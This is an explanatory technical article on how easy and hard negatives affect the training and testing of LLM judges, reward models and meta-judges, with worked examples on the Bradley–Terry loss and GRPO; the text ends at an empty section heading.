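# Easy negatives in training and testing models that judge other models' judgments

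## What is an easy negative, and what does judging a judgment mean?

In training and testing language models that evaluate text, an easy negative is a bad example that the model can reject from a surface cue, such as being off topic, empty, or garbled. Developers often train these models by showing them a good example beside a bad one, and the bad one is often obviously bad because such examples are easy to make. Many tests have the same design. These models now rank other models and supply the signal for training them, so developers need to know whether success on easy contrasts shows, or teaches, the ability to make the distinctions that matter.

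### Judges and reward models

A *judge* is a language model that evaluates answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge", and described two basic arrangements. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, which later papers call pointwise evaluation, it sees one answer and gives it a score. Either arrangement can include a reference solution. Pairwise comparison becomes impractical with many candidates, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates. Single-answer grading requires fewer judgments, but it can miss subtle differences, and its scores tend to shift when the judge model is replaced. Pairwise comparison also isn't always possible. *Counterfactual Pairwise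 Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) deals with judges that check each step of an AI agent as it works, when there is no alternative step to compare.

A *judgment* is the judge's whole output. It contains a verdict, which is either a choice or a score, and usually some reasons for the verdict. In 2023, GPT-4's verdicts matched those of human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans matched each other.

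A *reward model* gives an answer a numerical score, which developers use to train another model or to pick the best of several answers. Its usual training data are *preference pairs*: two candidates for the same input, with a label that marks one as better (the *chosen* one) and the other as worse (the *rejected* one). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the standard mathematics, the Bradley–Terry model. If the scores of the chosen and rejected answers are r_c and r_r, the predicted probability that a rater prefers the chosen one is

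σ(r_c − r_r), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A lead of zero gives 50%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. Some raters also record how much better the chosen answer is, but according to the textbook, most developers drop that information and keep only which answer was chosen. So a rejected answer that was almost as good gets the same label as one that was off topic.

The *negative* is the candidate with the worse label, in training or in a test. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists several possible sources: the model that wrote the chosen answer, an earlier version of that model, a generator designed to be adversarial, and human writers. The Self-Taught Evaluator is a judge trained on synthetic pairs in which the negative was a model's answer to a slightly different question.

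### Wrong answers about boiling water

The good answer to the question "What is the boiling point of water at sea level, in degrees Celsius?" is "100 °C". The four negatives below are ordered from easiest to hardest.

- "The capital of France is Paris." A judge needs no physics to reject this. It only has to notice that the words have nothing to do with water.
- An empty answer. This one contains nothing off topic and nothing false, so the judge has to notice an absence, but a character count would do.
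- "212 °F". This is true, and it is even the same temperature. It answers a neighbouring question, the one about Fahrenheit, and to reject it the judge has to hold the answer against the request.
- "90 °C". The topic, the unit and the format are all in order. The judge has to know, or work out, that the number is wrong.

The first two are easy negatives. The last two are *hard negatives*, which a judge can reject only by checking the quality in question. "212 °F" is a *near miss*, a fluent, on-topic answer that fails the request. "90 °C" is a *minimal edit*, a small change that alters the correct verdict and leaves the rest as it was. A negative's difficulty doesn't measure how bad the answer is. "90 °C" looks more like the right answer than "212 °F" does, but nobody can use it, while someone with a Fahrenheit thermometer could use "212 °F".

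The harder a negative is, the greater the risk that it is actually a good answer. For the boiling point of water, "99.97 °C" is the more precise value on the modern temperature scale, so a data set that marked it as worse than "100 °C" would contain a *mislabelled negative*. *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (2020), on models that learn to represent data by telling examples apart, proposes that the most useful negatives are those the model currently represents as similar to the positive. Those are also the negatives most likely to need the same label as the positive.

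*Natural errors* are wrong answers that a strong model gives without being asked to. A strong model almost never gets the boiling point of water at sea level wrong. But if asked about a town at 1,600 metres, it might recall that the boiling point drops by about one degree per 300 metres, use the altitude in feet by mistake, and answer 82 °C instead of about 95, with the rest of the working correct. Natural errors have no fixed place in the ranking, because some are glaring and others come from a gap in knowledge that the judge shares.

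How easy an error is to judge also depends on who made it. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four judges grade 224 real high-school exam answers and 224 solutions to the same problems written by models imitating students. All four graded the models' solutions more accurately. Gemini 3 Pro was off by two points or more on 12.8% of the models' solutions and 28.7% of the real answers. The real answers could still be graded consistently, since a second human grader who checked 50 of them never differed from the first by two points or more. A judge tested only on imitation mistakes can therefore look much more reliable than it will be on real ones.

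### One level up

A *meta-judge* evaluates judgments. Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026), in *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, describe it as a secondary evaluator or auditor that receives the original prompt, the answers and the judge's evaluation of them. Li, Mohamud and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges*, describe three roles: an actor writes answers, a judge evaluates the answers, and a meta-judge evaluates the judge's evaluations. Developers can use the meta-judge's evaluations to discard bad judgments, or to make preference pairs out of judgments and train a better judge on them. In meta-verification, a version of meta-judging used in mathematics, a second model checks whether the faults that a first model found in a proof are real.

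Suppose the answer under evaluation is "90 °C". The negatives are now judgments.

| Judgment of "90 °C" | What is wrong with it | What a meta-judge must do to reject it |
|---|---|---|
| "Wrong. The value should be 100." | Nothing | (this is the good judgment) |
| "Correct. Paris is the capital of France." | It is about a different answer | Compare the topics |
| "Correct. It gives one clear value in the unit requested." | The verdict is the opposite of the right one, with fluent reasons | Know or work out that 90 is wrong |
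| "Wrong. The answer is in Fahrenheit, not Celsius." | The verdict is right and the reason is invented | Check the reason against the answer |

The third row is realistic. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges with human raters on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, and found that judges can give reasons that fit their own verdicts even when the humans reject those verdicts. A meta-judge that checks only for internal consistency will accept such judgments.

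The last row is more troublesome, because a common way of labelling judgments turns it into a positive. Li and colleagues count a judgment as true if its verdict matches the known label for the pair of answers. This method takes little work and is objective, but it counts the Fahrenheit judgment as true, so a meta-judge that approves it is marked correct.

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) give an example from their training data in *Judging the Justification*. The question is how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. One answer divides by the speed of light and gets about 6.62 hours. The other divides by 3,600 where it should multiply and gets about five minutes. Two judgments sampled from the same model both correctly prefer the first answer, so a label on the verdict cannot distinguish them. One judgment points to the conversion error, while the other calls the five-minute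 figure "factually correct" and prefers the first answer for its more standard presentation.

An invented reason is the hardest negative for a meta-judge that starts from the verdict, but it may be fairly easy for one that checks every claim against the answer. Sun and colleagues damaged 2,000 judgments in controlled ways and recorded which of their automatic scores fell. Their soundness score, which tests whether the stated evidence holds up, caught 90.5% of the judgments with fabricated evidence, while their score for whether the verdict follows from the reasons caught 19.5%. For flipped verdicts, the soundness score caught 1.0% and the other score caught 95.5%. These flipped verdicts contradicted the reasons given for them, so they are easier to catch than the negatives in the third row of the table, where the reasons support the mistake.

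### Negatives for training and negatives for testing

Training on a negative that the model already rejects changes the model little. Worse, if every rejected answer in the boiling-point data were about France, the model could get every pair right just by checking which answer mentions water. A cue like this, which predicts the label but isn't the quality the label is meant to record, is called a *shortcut*.

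*Are all negatives created equal in contrastive instance discrimination?* (2020) reports that, in image models, the hardest 5% of negatives were both necessary and sufficient for learning, while the easiest 95% were neither. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) studies code completion. It sorts wrong completions into three tiers by their "fool rate", roughly how often they pass for correct, and compares training on 5,000 examples from each. On the test, 32.7% of completions were exactly correct after training on the easy tier, 37.4% after the medium tier and 37.7% after the hard tier, so nearly all of the gain came from moving from easy to medium examples. Neither study trained a judge, so they give reason to expect a similar result in judges but don't show it.

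In testing, negatives are used to measure a model without changing it. Measuring how good a judge or meta-judge is, usually against trusted labels, is called *meta-evaluation*. The usual measures are accuracy, correlation with human scores, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance. An easy negative is useful here as a control. To anchor the scale, *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public-law exams, gives its judges the right solution, an answer that merely repeats the facts, and the model solution to a different case. A judge that gives the different case's solution a good mark should not be used.

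Passing such a control is hardly informative, though failing it is. When Zheng and colleagues showed judges two identical answers, the judges always called a tie. But when they padded an answer by putting a rephrased copy of its list above the original, two of the three judges, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases.

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, make the best case for caring about easy pairs. They point out that under the Bradley–Terry model, a reversed verdict on two texts of nearly equal quality is close to a coin flip and matters little, while a reversed verdict on texts far apart in quality is strong evidence of error. They had six small judges rank school texts from two collections, and counted a judge as consistent on a pair if it gave the same verdict with the texts in either order. Consistency on far-apart pairs correlated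 at 0.90 with how well a judge recovered the human ranking. For close pairs the correlation was 0.25, too weak to distinguish from noise with so few data points.

This result is real, but a pair far apart in quality doesn't necessarily contain an easy negative. Two pupils' essays can differ greatly in quality even when both are on topic, in full sentences and of similar length, so the judge still has to read them. Mistakes on close calls also matter less in a ranking, because they average out over many comparisons. That averaging doesn't help someone who needs to know whether this particular answer should have been 100. Brocai and Becker themselves expect close pairs to matter more as judges improve.

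### Hard for whom?

Psychologists who design exams use the Rasch model, in which the probability of a correct response is σ(θ − b), where θ is the respondent's ability and b is the item's difficulty. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies this model to judges. A judge whose ability is one unit above an item's difficulty gets the item right 73% of the time, and a judge one unit below gets it right 27% of the time, so whether an item is hard depends on the judge as well as the item.

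Even this is too simple, because in the Rasch model the items have the same order of difficulty for all respondents, whereas the order can differ between judges. A judge that is accurate on physics but overlooks details in instructions will reject "90 °C" and accept "212 °F", and another will do the reverse.

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, show how a test's difficulty can depend on the model used to filter it. Their benchmark, LLMBar, has 419 pairs of answers. In each pair, only one answer follows the instruction. For the largest group of difficult pairs, they found a similar but different instruction and used a polished answer to it as the negative, as in the "212 °F" example. They then discarded candidate pairs that most of a set of ChatGPT-based judges got right. As expected, ChatGPT scored below chance on the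 remaining pairs. Judges based on LLaMA-2 and Falcon also scored below chance, though they had no part in the filtering, while GPT-4 with a plain prompt reached 73.1%. A judge that could not tell the answers apart would score 50%, so scoring below that takes a cue that favors the wrong answer, such as polish.

Difficulty can also shift for a single model. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 would accept wrong answers to elementary maths problems that it could solve when asked separately, because the answers it was shown misled it. Over ten maths questions, each tried with the answers in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer 14 times out of 20. That fell to 6 when it was prompted to reason step by step, and to 3 when it was given a reference answer. More reasoning doesn't help every judge, though. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that on its hard set,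 weaker judges became much less stable when they had to give verdicts without explanations, while some of the strongest held steady or slightly improved.

Tests also become less able to distinguish between models over time. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) reports that verdict accuracy is close to its ceiling and no longer cleanly separates GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro from the other models the paper evaluates, but that agreement between a model's reasons and the reasons people gave still does.

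## How do training recipes produce the worse answer?

Human preference labels are expensive, and they become outdated as new models surpass the ones whose answers people labeled. One way to avoid both problems is to have a model write the worse answer on purpose, so that nobody has to label the pair. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) trained a judge entirely on such pairs, and several later projects have reused its recipe or data.

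### The Self-Taught Evaluator

The instructions come from WildChat, a large collection of real requests to chatbots. Wang and colleagues used a model to sort them by category and kept the 20,582 it classed as reasoning, because they expected those to be challenging.

1. A model answers the instruction in the ordinary way. (They used Mixtral, an open-weight model.) This is the chosen answer.
2. The same model sees the instruction and the answer, and writes a modified instruction that is "highly relevant but not semantically identical" to the first.
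3. It writes the best answer it can to the modified instruction. This answer becomes the negative for the *original* instruction.
4. A judge sees the original instruction with the two answers in random order, and produces 15 judgments.
5. A filter removes every judgment whose verdict disagrees with the label. One of the remaining judgments, picked at random, goes into the training set. If none remain, the whole pair is discarded.
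6. Fine-tuning on the kept judgments gives a better judge, which produces the judgments for the next round.

Mixtral supplied the judgments for the first round, and the judge being trained supplied them in later rounds. Each round of fine-tuning started again from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, so only the better data carried over.

Over five rounds, the judge's score rose from 75.4 to 88.3 on RewardBench, a test made of preference pairs about chat, safety and reasoning. More than half of the rise came in the first round, which brought the score to 83.9. The same starting model reached 87.0 at best when Wang and colleagues trained it over several rounds on HelpSteer2, a data set with human labels. The judge improved less on tests made of human preferences between ordinary model answers. Its agreement with human votes on MT-Bench went from 77.8% to 78.9%, and its accuracy on held-out HelpSteer2 pairs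 went from 65.5% to 71.0%.

### What the filter throws away

Suppose the judge reaches the labelled verdict with probability p on each try, independently of the other tries. Then the filter keeps a pair within 15 tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^15. If p is one half, the filter removes about one pair in 33,000. If p is 10%, it keeps 79% of pairs, and if p is 1%, it keeps 14%. So the filter is lenient, and it mostly removes pairs on which the judge is almost always wrong.

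Some of the pairs the filter removes are mislabelled, and the training set is better without them. Others are the hardest pairs in the data, with negatives so polished that the judge gets them wrong every time. The judge could learn the most from these pairs. The filter can't separate the two groups because it only checks whether the judge's verdict matches the label.

The leniency also admits judgments that are right by luck. A judge that chose at random would get nearly every pair into the training set, along with whatever reasons it gave when it happened to choose correctly. One of the training examples that Wang and colleagues print looks like a case of this. The user asks for the "difference in percentage between 16200 and 12000". Both answers reach 35% by the same steps, but one calls the result a percentage difference and the other calls it a percentage increase. The modified instruction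 was evidently too close to the original, so the "worse" answer is just as good. The kept judgment finds no error in either answer and prefers the first for its terminology, so training on it teaches a judge to choose by wording.

Wang and colleagues expected the training set to grow as the judge improved, because a better judge finds a correct judgment for more pairs. They called this "a kind of automatic curriculum". Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, later measured such growth in judges of answers about images. Their filter is stricter, since the judge has to be right with the answers in both orders, and the share of data that passed it rose from 19% initially to 43% by the fourth round. The training set does therefore grow as the judge improves, but a hard pair can enter it only after the judge has got that pair right at least once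 without being trained on it.

Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, filtered in the opposite direction. They had two judges try each new pair and discarded the pairs that both got right, as too easy. This filter risks keeping mislabelled pairs, because a sensible judge will disagree with a wrong label. Park and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 check separately that a modified instruction asked for something different, or that an answer meant to be wrong was wrong. The checks and the difficulty filter together removed about 60% of what they had generated. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* also departs from the Self-Taught Evaluator, using a separate auditor model instead of the judge's own verdicts.

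### Why not just ask for a bad answer?

It would be simpler to skip the modified instruction and tell a model to answer the original one badly. Wang and colleagues tried this on the same instructions. The resulting judge scored 80.7 on RewardBench, against 83.8 for the modified-instruction method. (Their tables give 83.5 for what appears to be the same setting, which makes little difference.)

Three points is a small gap, and the paper's other results give reasons not to put much weight on it.

 

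The starting model scored 75.4, so even the plain request for a bad answer produced 5.3 of the 8.4 points gained. Other choices in the recipe mattered about as much as the source of the negatives. When Llama instead of Mixtral judged Mixtral's answers, the score fell from 83.9 to 80.0. With coding instructions instead of reasoning ones, the score was 79.4.

Park and colleagues first asked GPT-4 for wrong answers that would exploit a particular bias in judges, but had trouble getting the level of difficulty they wanted. They got better results by naming the type of error: a wrong fact, an incomplete answer, irrelevant additions, a missing part, or a departure from the instruction. Their model example is a fluent paragraph about the kookaburra whose only error is saying that the bird is native to Korea. A request for a specific error produces a much harder negative than "write a bad answer"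 might.

They also used modified instructions, but had a weaker model answer the original instruction and GPT-4 answer the modified one, so the negative, GPT-4's answer, was usually the more impressive text. Their final data set had 3,062 of these pairs and 5,442 pairs in which the negative contained errors that had been asked for. They then retrained the judge, leaving out each kind of pair in turn.

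| Training data | LLMBar | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of negative | 81.4 | 88.7 | 80.5 |
| Without modified instructions | 67.2 | 88.5 | 80.1 |
| Without requested errors | 77.6 | 83.3 | 77.1 |

The modified instructions made a large difference on LLMBar and almost none elsewhere, while the requested errors added three to five points on all three tests. Park and colleagues point to the likely reason, which is that part of LLMBar is also built by modifying instructions. The Self-Taught Evaluator also gained most on RewardBench's hard chat pairs, most of which come from LLMBar. Some of the advantage of modified instructions over requested bad answers may therefore come from the training data being built in the same way as the test data.

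### What later recipes kept and changed

Saha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained EvalPlanner, a judge that writes a plan for evaluating answers to the instruction and then carries it out. They took 17,588 WildChat pairs for general instructions straight from the Self-Taught Evaluator and added 4,141 mathematics pairs built on MATH, a set of competition problems. For the mathematics pairs, Mixtral attempted each problem several times without being asked to make mistakes. Solutions that reached the known answer became the chosen ones, and the rest became the negatives.

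EvalPlanner also learns from judgments with the wrong verdict, which the Self-Taught Evaluator discards. For each pair of answers, the model samples five plans and carries out each one eight times, four times in each order of the answers. Training then contrasts judgments that reach the right verdict with judgments that reach the wrong one, making the former more likely relative to the latter. EvalPlanner still drops answer pairs for which no judgment reaches the right verdict.

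Saha and colleagues trained one judge on 2,500 instructions from MATH and another on 2,500 from WildChat. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, the MATH-trained judge scored 93.4 and the WildChat-trained judge 89.3. On hard chat questions, the WildChat-trained judge did better, scoring 82.9 against 79.8. The two training sets differ in subject matter as well as in type of negative, so the comparison doesn't show which was responsible. Wang and colleagues' comparison has the same problem. Their judge trained on right and wrong solutions to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, scored 79.3 overall, but the one trained on modified instructions about coding also scored only 79.4.

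Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, reused EvalPlanner's data, which they count as 17,000 WildChat and 5,000 MATH prompts, but changed the training method. J1 learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. This method doesn't require discarding pairs in advance, but it has a similar effect to the old filter. It compares each of five sampled judgments with their average, so a pair on which all five fail does not train the judge towards the right verdict. The 70-billion-parameter J1 scored 69.6 on PPE, a large test of preferences and correctness, compared with 67.9 for EvalPlanner. On RewardBench, J1 scored slightly lower, 93.3 compared with 93.8. Because both judges had the same pairs, these results compare training methods, and the paper did not test different negatives.

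Lin and colleagues had to change the negatives directly, because their judge evaluates answers about images. For captions and other long answers, a model rewrote one or two details and kept the style and length. For questions with short answers, the model answered each question 16 times. If at least five answers agreed, the most common answer became the chosen one, and a random different answer became the negative. They rejected simply swapping the answer, say from A to D, because such pairs can be "trivially easy".

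The most common answer can be wrong, so Lin and colleagues also tried using the known correct answers as labels. Surprisingly, the majority labels gave better judges, by 8.6% on average on one set of reasoning questions and 9.5% on one set of visual questions. This was partly because more majority-labelled pairs passed the judge's filter, presumably because a judge built on the same model tends to agree with that model's most common answer. Cutting the majority-labelled set to the size of the correct-answer set shrank the advantage but didn't remove it.

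Lin and colleagues explain the rest by pointing to correct verdicts reached for bad reasons. In their example, one answer miscopies digits from an image, and the judge correctly prefers the other answer, but only because that answer describes the font and layout. It is unclear why majority labels would fix this, since the same filter applies to them.

Over four rounds, the judge's accuracy on VL-RewardBench, a test for judges of image answers, rose from 0.38 to 0.54. Its accuracy on safety questions in a second test rose only from 0.32 to 0.33. Lin and colleagues attribute the small safety gain to the negatives, none of which were deliberately made harmful or biased.

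### Cost, certainty and difficulty

| Source of the negative | Cost | Certainty of the label | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to an unrelated question | Almost nothing | Very high | Very low |
| Requested bad answer | One model call | Fairly high, as the model sometimes answers well by accident | Hard to control, higher if the request names an error |
| Answer to a modified instruction | One or two model calls | Depends on how far the instruction moved | Often a polished near miss |
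| Inserted error | One model call or a short program | High if the original was right | Anything from broken formatting to one false detail |
| Sampled wrong answer | Several model calls and a way to check answers | High where a reliable check exists | Depends on the model and the problem |

Unrelated answers are the cheapest to produce, and developers mostly add them to other data. All the synthetic sources are cheap compared with human labeling. Lin and colleagues estimate that their whole project took about 400 GPU hours, and that human labels for an equivalent data set would have cost $500,000 to $1 million.

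When developers insert errors themselves, they know what is wrong and where. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) uses a program to damage correct tool calls, the structured commands a model uses to operate other software. Finding some of the damage, such as a missing argument, requires comparing the call with the request, but malformed formatting is an easy negative that any parser would catch. The label is less reliable when the original text came from a model. Lin and colleagues could not verify their original captions, and changing a detail that was already wrong might even correct it.

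Inserted errors may also differ from the ones models really make. *ProJudge* (2025), which trains judges to check solutions step by step, concedes that insertion "sacrifices some realism" and so adds solutions from nine models with whatever mistakes they contained. GPT-4o had to find those mistakes, so the labels on these more realistic solutions are less certain than the labels on inserted errors.

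Sampled wrong answers avoid this trade-off when a problem has a checkable answer. How hard they are to spot then depends on which model wrote them, so *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* samples from twelve models, some weak and some strong, to get a mixture. Programming is an especially good case because tests give partial scores. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) trains a judge of code on 20,000 model-written programs for competition problems, scored by an automatic grader. Only 15% were fully correct. Of the failures, 46.8% scored between 76 and 99, so they probably contained subtle bugs that most of the official tests missed. This provides thousands of near misses with trustworthy labels, without anyone having to design them. Advice and essays have no such grader, so the general-purpose recipes still rely on modified instructions.

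Another option, which takes more compute, is to train a model to make convincing mistakes. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) rewards a model for solutions that a reward model rates as well reasoned but that end in a wrong answer. The paper uses these solutions as negatives for models that solve problems, so it doesn't show how they would affect a judge.

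## What does a model learn from a pair it already gets right?

A model learns very little from a pair it already gets right if the training method accounts for how wrong the model still is. Reward-model training and reinforcement learning both do this, in different ways. Fine-tuning a judge on its own correct judgments does not, so easy pairs stay in the data at full weight.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

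Let Δ = r_c − r_r be the score gap between the chosen and the rejected answer, so that σ(Δ) is the Bradley–Terry probability of the right order. Training minimizes the loss

L = −log σ(Δ).

Each training step changes the model in proportion to the slope of this loss. The derivative of σ is σ(1 − σ), so the slope is

dL/dΔ = −(1 − σ(Δ)).

The slope is negative, so training widens the gap. The size of the slope, 1 − σ(Δ), is the probability that the model still gives to the wrong order.

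| Gap Δ | Probability given to the right order | Size of the slope |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 0.88 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.12 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 0.0025 |

The loss gradient on the gap is about 200 times as large for an undecided pair as for a settled pair with a gap of 6. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls this "implicit hard-example mining", because the loss gives more weight to hard pairs without anyone having to select them. Settled pairs still contribute, and a thousand of them at a gap of 6 add about as much gradient as five undecided pairs.

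The factor of 200 applies to the gap, but training adjusts the model's parameters, θ. By the chain rule, the gradient is −(1 − σ(Δ)) · ∇θ(r_c − r_r), and the second factor, ∇θ(r_c − r_r), also varies from pair to pair. A typical reward model turns each answer into a vector h, and a final layer turns the vector into a score. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the size of the gradient for that final layer is (1 − σ(Δ)) · ‖h_c − h_r‖, where ‖h_c − h_r‖ is the distance between the two vectors. For the rest of the network, the paper derives an upper bound proportional to the same distance.

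Two answers that differ only in a number, such as "100 °C" and "90 °C", have nearly the same vector, so the pair gets a weak update even when the model ranks it wrongly. If an unrelated answer is ten times as far from "100 °C" as "90 °C" is, its pair gets a larger update than a "90 °C" pair the model scores equally, until the model scores "100 °C" about 3 higher than the unrelated answer. In RewardBench, the reasoning pairs had the closest vectors and the smallest gradients. When Xie and colleagues divided out the distance, accuracy on reasoning rose by three to eight points in all four comparisons, while the overall average rose by less than two.

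The distance between a pair's two answers matters most at the start of training. A new scorer gives roughly the same score to everything, so every pair has a gap near 0 and a slope near 0.5, however easy it is. The pairs with the most dissimilar answers then change the scorer most, and pairs with unrelated answers are likely to be among them. Easy pairs can therefore strongly influence which features a scorer first learns to use, even though they hardly affect it later.

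A model can still learn from a pair that it already ranks correctly. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used the same loss to train a model that scores single steps of a solution. They discarded every pair that the model ranked wrongly, arguing that it could not learn from such pairs reliably. The model's scores run from 0 to 1, so the gap within a pair cannot exceed 1 and the slope of the loss never falls below 0.27, even for correctly ranked pairs. The full method, which also added new negatives, cut the share of wrong steps that the model accepted from 69% to 47%, but the share of correct steps that it rejected rose from 4% to 13%.

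### Group-relative reinforcement learning

Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning to train judges that write out their reasons. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes rewarding the final verdict as the dominant approach. Whitehouse and colleagues trained the judge J1 with a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

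For each pair, the judge writes a group of G judgments. Judgment i receives a reward R_i, which is 1 if its verdict is correct and 0 if not. If m is the mean reward in the group and s is the standard deviation, the *advantage* of judgment i is

A_i = (R_i − m) / s,

or 0 if all the rewards are equal. Training makes judgments with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to its size. For a group of eight:

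| Correct verdicts | m | s | Advantage of each correct judgment | Advantage of each wrong judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | (none) |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |

When all eight verdicts are correct, the judge learns nothing from the pair, though some versions, including the smaller J1, still penalize drift from the starting model. With seven correct, the training signal is still fairly strong. The one wrong verdict carries as much weight as the seven correct ones together, and the positive advantages add up to 2.65. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) shows that the maximum is 4, reached when half the verdicts are correct.

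If the judge is right with probability p on each try, the probability that all G verdicts agree is p^G + (1 − p)^G, as *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) points out. For J1's groups of five, this is 6% at p = 0.5, 59% at p = 0.9 and 95% at p = 0.99. The judge writes all five judgments whether or not they agree, so easy pairs take as much computation as useful ones.

The GRPO formula treats pairs the model always gets wrong the same way as pairs it always gets right. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, a confidently misranked pair produces almost twice the gradient of an undecided one. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) calls GRPO "a natural curriculum" because it concentrates on prompts at the edge of the model's ability. That description fits judges slightly less well, because they can pick the better of two answers by guessing. *Spurious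 Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) warns that a rare correct output gets a large advantage even if the model reached it by chance. If only one verdict in eight is correct, it gets an advantage of +2.65. If the negative is mislabelled, the verdict that gets this advantage is the only one that was actually wrong.

Whether a model can still learn from a pair it gets right also depends on what the developer rewards. Whitehouse and colleagues tried rewarding the judge only when it was right with the answers in both orders. On the part of the PPE test that has checkable answers, the smaller J1 was then right in both orders on 43.9% of pairs, up from 39.1%, though its accuracy in a single order fell by almost a point. When every sampled judgment of a pair reaches the correct verdict, Sun and colleagues contrast the best-reasoned judgment with the worst-reasoned one, provided the two differ enough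 in quality, so the pair can still teach the model about reasoning.

### Fine-tuning on correct judgments

Easy pairs almost always pass the Self-Taught Evaluator's filter, which keeps a pair if at least one of 15 judgments is correct. Suppose a data set has 800 easy pairs that the judge gets right 99% of the time and 200 hard pairs that it gets right 2% of the time. The filter keeps all the easy pairs and about 52 of the hard ones, so the share of easy pairs rises from 80% to 94%. Each surviving pair contributes one judgment, however easy it is.

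The loss on a correct judgment J is −log π(J), where π(J) is the probability that the judge writes J. Let p again be the probability that it reaches the correct verdict. Among correct judgments, J appears with probability π(J)/p. Weighting ∇log π(J) by this probability gives ∇π(J)/p, and summing over all correct judgments gives an average update direction of ∇p/p, which makes a correct verdict more likely. If p is already close to 1, this average is close to zero.

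But training uses one judgment, several hundred words long, not the average. So an easy pair mostly teaches the judge to write like the judgment that happened to be kept. This can help it learn a format, but teaches it little about telling good answers from bad ones.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, also filtered out easy pairs when training DeepSeek-GRM, a judge built at the Chinese company DeepSeek. They discarded incorrect judgments, along with any pair that the model judged correctly on every try, which they called "too easy". For pairs the model rarely got right, they could add the correct choice to the prompt, but some of the resulting judgments skipped the reasoning. The fine-tuned judge averaged 68.8 across their tests, compared with 66.1 without any of these filtered judgments. They didn't separately test the effect of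 discarding easy pairs, so its contribution is unknown.

### A scorer that only looks for a temperature

Easy pairs waste computation and, more harmfully, can let a model learn shortcuts. Suppose the question is at what temperature water boils, and a scorer checks only whether an answer gives a temperature. It always ranks "100 °C" above "The capital of France is Paris", but it gives "100 °C" and "90 °C" the same score, so it does no better than chance at choosing between them.

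Unrelated answers can't fix this, however many we add. Let T be 1 if an answer gives a temperature and 0 otherwise, let K be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and let the score be aT + bK. The correct answer scores a + b and an unrelated answer scores 0, so the gap is a + b. The loss depends only on that gap, so it is the same for a pure temperature checker (a = 6, b = 0) and a real judge of correctness (a = 0, b = 6). When the wrong answer is "90 °C", the gap is b, which is 0 for the checker and 6 for the real judge.

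What a model learns from an easy pair depends on what it detects most readily. Suppose it detects correctness (K) a tenth as strongly as topic (T), so the score is aT + 0.1bK. If both weights start at zero, b grows a tenth as fast as a, and correctness contributes 1% as much to the gap as topic does. When the gap on unrelated answers reaches 6, the gap on "90 °C" is only 0.06, a predicted probability of 51.5%. By then the slope on the unrelated pairs has fallen to 0.0025, so more of them will hardly help. A single "90 °C" pair would change b about 200 times as much as another unrelated pair.

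The other training methods don't remove the shortcut either. In GRPO, a model that chooses by looking for a temperature earns the full reward, and once every verdict is correct, the advantage is zero, so training doesn't correct the reasoning. The filter for fine-tuning also accepts the model's judgment.

The damage appears when developers use the scorer to choose among answers. Agrawal and colleagues consider a judge that accepts every correct answer and a fraction α of the wrong ones. If a fraction q of a model's answers are correct, then an answer the judge accepts from a very large sample is correct with probability q / (q + (1 − q)α). If every sampled answer is a temperature, the temperature checker accepts them all, so α = 1 and the probability is q, the same as picking an answer at random.

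Harder negatives can contain shortcuts too. Agrawal and colleagues warn that artificial edits may leave traces that a model can exploit. If an editing program always lowered the temperature, for instance, the model could learn to prefer the higher number. They instead take a later step from the same solution and present it too early. Such a step has no traces of editing and may even be true, so the model has to check whether it follows from the earlier steps. But learning to spot a step that comes too early may not help the model spot a wrong number.

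### Why near negatives should teach more

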